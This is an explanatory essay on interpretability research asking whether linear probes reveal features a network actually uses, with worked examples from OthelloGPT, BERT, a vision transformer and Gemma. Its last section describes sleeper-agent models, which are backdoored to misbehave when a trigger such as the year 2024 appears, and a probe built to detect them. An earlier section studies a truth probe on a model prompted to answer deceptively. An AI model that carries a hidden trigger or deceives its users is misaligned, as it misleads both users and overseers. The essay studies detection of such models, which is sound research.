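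Such faint traces are common even for properties that a network does compute. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to output both an easy feature and a hard one without errors on new data. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5 percent. One reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first. Lampinen and colleagues report that training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and that similar biases occur in transformers.

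A slow probe cannot explain all the results, however. Kumar and colleagues also got about 50 percent with artificial sentences and a much simpler encoder, for which they generally used a learning rate 500 times higher and ten passes. That encoder passed its word vectors through a layer of only 50 units, and this small size may have mattered, as size did for the BiLSTMs and the letter c. Running the same probe on RoBERTa before fine-tuning would help separate these explanations. If the probe failed there too, its failure after fine-tuning would be little evidence of what fine-tuning had removed.

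### Needed elsewhere, or needed earlier

Some properties that the task does not need take real work to compute, so they are hard to explain as information left over from the input. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. Pieces change colour during the game, so working out the board from the moves is not trivial. Many squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but probes can still recover their contents better than chance.

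Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this to the way transformers learn. They divided the training signal that shapes a feature at a given position into three parts:

- Direct learning comes from errors in predicting the very next token.
- Pre-caching comes from errors at later positions, which can look back at this one and reuse what it computed.
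- Circuit sharing arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also happens at others.

To measure the three parts, Rofin and colleagues trained OthelloGPT twice with the same random seed and data. At each step of the second run, they calculated how far each part moved the network towards its final features. For squares that mattered to the next move, direct learning had a clearly positive effect. For the other squares, its effect was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both had positive effects. Probes did worse on the squares that didn't matter, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

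These squares aren't needed for the next move, but they can affect which moves are legal later in the game or in another game, so the main task as a whole needs them. A control dataset is stricter because the property cannot help on any example. But the result suggests that a property probed at one position in a language model may be needed elsewhere even if the next word doesn't depend on it.

Information may also outlast the stage of training at which it was most useful. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed two Pythia language models at 19 points in their training. Early on, the models' predictions came to resemble a simple rule that assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. The resemblance was closest after 256 of 143,000 steps in the smaller model and after 128 in the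 larger. The predictions then moved away from the rule, but probes could still decode a token's frequency about as well as before.

The models may still have been using frequency, since a prediction that depends on context can also take frequency into account. Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient of the prediction error lay along the directions their probes had found. For several properties, including part of speech, this share peaked early and then declined while the property remained decodable. They warn that even a high share is not evidence that the model uses the property, because they measured the gradient without changing the representation.

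## What would show that a model uses what a probe finds?

The direct way to test whether a model uses a property is to change how the representation encodes that property and see whether the output changes. Giulianelli and colleagues tried this kind of intervention on an LSTM language model, using subject-verb agreement as the task. After "The keys to the old cabinet" (an invented example), the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular.

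Researchers trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether the main verb is singular or plural. Then they ran the model on test sentences, paused it just after the subject, and shifted the activations slightly in the direction that moved the probe's prediction towards the correct answer before letting the model process the rest of the sentence. The model preferred the correct verb form in 78.1 percent of sentences without the intervention and in 85.4 percent with it. On nonsense sentences, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type, accuracy rose from 70.7 to 75.6 percent.

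The test set had only 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the gains amount to about three original sentences and 18 nonsense ones. But a shift along directions that the model does not use would not be expected to favour the correct verb, so the probes had probably found something the model uses.

### Removing a property from BERT

Another kind of intervention takes the property away. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the final representations of BERT, a transformer that learns to predict words from their context. Their procedure has four steps:

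1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representation h. The probe's weights w define a direction.
2. Remove the part of h that lies along this direction, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. The probe's score is now the same for every word.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most frequent value.
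4. Feed the result to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

For a property with more than two values, each round removes one direction per value. Losing any information might hurt word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
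|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe could tell whether a word starts a phrase 85.12 percent of the time, compared with 59.25 percent for always giving the more frequent answer. Yet removing this information from BERT's vectors did not hurt word prediction. Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut word prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions cut it by fewer than five. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 of the vectors' 768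 dimensions, and removing any 738 leaves very little to predict words from.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (a rank correlation of about 0.09). But they tested only six properties, too few for even a correlation of 0.77 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The number of directions they removed also varied from 22 to 738, which affects how much word prediction worsens. Phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation, because they are a clear case of a property that can be decoded but isn't needed at that point in the model, and one such case is enough to show that this is possible.

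Even in that case, Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. BERT could also see the word it had to predict in this experiment, which is why its accuracy started at 94 percent. When they hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71 to 56.89 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.46 percent. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word from its context.

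Belinkov contrasts these results with those of Giulianelli and colleagues, but the two are compatible because a model uses only some of the properties that probes find.

### Damage without use

Amnesic probing treats a drop in accuracy after a property is removed as a sign that the model uses that property. Kumar and colleagues showed that removal can also damage a classifier that ignores the property. They illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a representation with one dimension for profession and one for gender.

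In a version with invented numbers, each person is a point (p, g), where p is +1 or −1 depending on profession, and g is positive for men and negative for women. The classifier uses only the sign of p. The three men are at (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and the three women are at (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −3).

The sign of g is enough to identify everyone's gender. But a common way to train a linear classifier is to maximise its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest example. A probe that uses only g has a margin of 1, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that uses p + g also classifies everyone correctly, and it has a larger margin of √2 (about 1.41). Maximising the margin therefore produces a probe that partly relies on profession.

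Removing this probe's direction replaces p with (p − g)/2. The man at (1, 3) now has a profession value of −1 and the woman at (1, −3) has a value of 2. They have the same profession, but the classifier now gives them different answers. It gets only two of the six people right, and another two end up exactly on its boundary. In amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier had used gender, but the removal itself made the classifier depend on gender.

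Kumar and colleagues proved that a maximum-margin probe will mix in features of the main task if those features also separate the property's values among the examples nearest the boundary. This happens even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

They then tested removal on classifiers that were trained on control datasets and meant not to use the property. On MultiNLI, removing negation eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. They also used two sets of tweets. In one, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the property to remove was the author's gender. In the other, the task was to detect whether a tweet's sentiment was positive, and the property was the author's race. Accuracy fell below 60 percent on both tasks when the property and the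 answer were correlated.

These experiments assume that a classifier won't use a property that never varied in its training data. The earlier example with a constant tense term showed that this isn't guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues' measure of use on real data can't rule out such use, because it compares each classifier with one trained while the property was constant. They did change the property in the input and measure how the prediction changed, but only on artificial sentences. One could run a similar check for tense by rewriting past-tense pairs in the present, keeping those whose correct answer stays the same, and testing whether the model's answers also stay the same.

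The proof doesn't depend on this assumption, since its classifier is built to ignore the property. But there is reason to doubt some of the results on BERT. Part of speech is closely related to the word that BERT has to predict, so the probes for it may have removed directions that distinguish individual words. Comparing with random directions doesn't rule this out, because random directions are less likely to carry information about the word.

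As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true part of speech back as an extra input and retrained its final layer, and accuracy recovered to 97.26 percent. But this check can also mislead. In the example with six people, the original classifier never used gender, yet a linear classifier retrained with each person's gender as an input can get all six professions right again.

A drop in accuracy is therefore ambiguous. When accuracy doesn't drop, as with phrase starts, the cause can't be that too much was removed, but there could be other causes. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may hold the same information in another form or reach the same answer in another way.

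### What if the probe does badly?

Elazar and colleagues argue that a poor probe result is more informative than a good one because a model can't use information that its representation lacks. They write that if a probe does no better than chance, the information "cannot be used by the model, to begin with".

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested how decodability relates to use in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. It classifies the image from an extra vector, called the CLS token, which collects information from the whole image. They trained the network on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it made no errors.

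They intervened by activation patching, which copies part of a network's activations from its run on one image into its run on another. When one image contained objects A and B and the other contained only A, they copied the vector for A's patch from the two-object run into the same position in the one-object run. The patch looks identical in both images, but copying its vector in the middle layers changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. Linear probes could not reliably predict the total count from such vectors at those layers.

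The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes predicted the count from the object patches with over 90 percent accuracy but copying those vectors no longer affected the answer. Probes on the CLS token reached about 90 percent accuracy in the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang think the network may gather the count from the patches in its middle layers and store it in the CLS token, so that what the patches contain afterwards doesn't affect the answer.

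The study shows that information can affect a network's output even when a probe has trouble finding it. It tested one network on simple images and used 20 pairs for patching. Its probes did poorly on the middle layers but still above chance, so the study doesn't refute the claim that a model can't use information that is absent.

Part of the reason may be that the probes were trained to predict the wrong thing. When Huang and Chang copied a vector from an image with three objects into one with a single object, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. The vector may contain only a rough signal that there are more objects elsewhere, which wouldn't help much in predicting an exact count. The probes also had only about 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers.

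Even when a probe scores at chance, the information may still be present, because decoder-only language models almost always preserve their whole input, even if it is hard to extract. A negative result would rule out use only if the probe could find every form of the information that the rest of the model could use.

### Easy features and later use

Probes can be better at predicting what a model will learn to use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The training data contained a target feature that always gave the right answer and a spurious feature that usually went with it. In one case, the target was agreement between the verb and its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. The researchers then added counterexamples, which had the spurious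 feature but not the target, and measured how many a model needed before it relied on the target alone.

Before fine-tuning, they used description length to measure how easy each feature was to extract. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. The quicker a classifier learns to predict a feature accurately, the fewer bits it takes. Across 20 pairs of features, models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another transformer.

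An experiment with number sequences shows how large the effect can be. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. Counterexamples making up 0.1 percent of the data were enough when the target was the presence of the number 1, which is equally easy to detect. But when the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even with many counterexamples.

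This is evidence that ease of decoding matters, but it doesn't show that a model already uses a decodable property. Both features in these experiments helped to predict the label, whereas the property in a control dataset doesn't. Lovering and colleagues also let the classifier adjust all the model's weights when they measured description length, instead of probing a frozen representation. They note that they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to adopt a feature.

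### A truth probe in Gemma

Researchers now apply probes to properties such as whether a statement is true. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true statement has a 98 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one.

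To find out which parts of the probe's direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a fixed set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes to each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-16 lists shared only two features, and the two top-200 lists shared 22.

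They then subtracted groups of features from the activations and counted how many answers changed:

| What Tiwari and colleagues removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Features ranked high on both lists | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| Features ranked high only for the probe | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from garbled output. However, Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer, which gave those features an advantage. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2 percent for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones.

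The probe did find something that the model uses, since removing its whole direction changed 18 percent of the answers. The weak results came from removing features chosen only by their alignment with the probe, which ignores how active a feature is. Removing a feature that points in almost the same direction as the probe does little if the feature is near zero on most statements. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6 percent of the answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

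Removing the shared features did not make the model honest either. In a test on 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct. The study covers one model and mainly one layer, so the percentages may not hold for other models or layers.

Drawing on the wider literature, Barez and colleagues similarly recommend using probes for "hypothesis generation" and interventions such as patching to test the hypotheses. They consider it inappropriate to use probes to claim that a model uses a property, or to conclude from low accuracy that a representation does not encode it.

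### What is irrelevant to predicting text?

Ravichander and colleagues expected control datasets to work for most text classification tasks with a small set of labels. A language model instead chooses from all the tokens in its vocabulary. When the answer is a verb, it depends on tense, because "walks" and "walked" are different answers. A dataset without variation in tense would therefore lack many of the answers the model is supposed to learn.

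Almost any property of a text helps to predict some word, so few properties are irrelevant to word prediction. Researchers can instead ask whether the model uses a particular property to produce a particular output on particular inputs. Tiwari and colleagues did this by measuring only the choice between "True" and "False" after one kind of prompt. The answer may differ for other outputs of the same model. BERT's predictions, for example, depended slightly on phrase boundaries when the word being predicted was hidden and not at all when it was visible.

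### Detectors and explanations

Some probes don't need to identify what a model uses. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between its average activations when the answer was yes and when it was no. Finding this direction required no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and scoring new inputs along it separated triggered from normal ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

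MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this success to how much the activations differ between the two cases, which makes them separable along many directions. The detector's direction may therefore play no part in causing the harmful behaviour, but that doesn't matter if the purpose is to raise an alarm.

A detector needs to be accurate on the inputs it receives in use, including rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every million requests are harmful, and a probe catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In a million requests, it will flag 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms will be false. This may be acceptable if the probe only selects requests for a closer check, but not if it blocks them automatically.

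Knowing what a detector relies on can still help predict when it will fail. The gender probe in the earlier example relied partly on profession, so it would make more errors in a population where gender and profession were related differently. If a detector relies on a trace that the model doesn't use, further training could erase the trace and leave the harmful behaviour intact.

Using a probe to explain a model's behaviour requires evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. The truth probe on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.98, so it could be a good detector for statements like those in the experiment. But removing the probe's direction left about 82 percent of the model's answers unchanged, so the probe explains much less about how the model chooses its answers.
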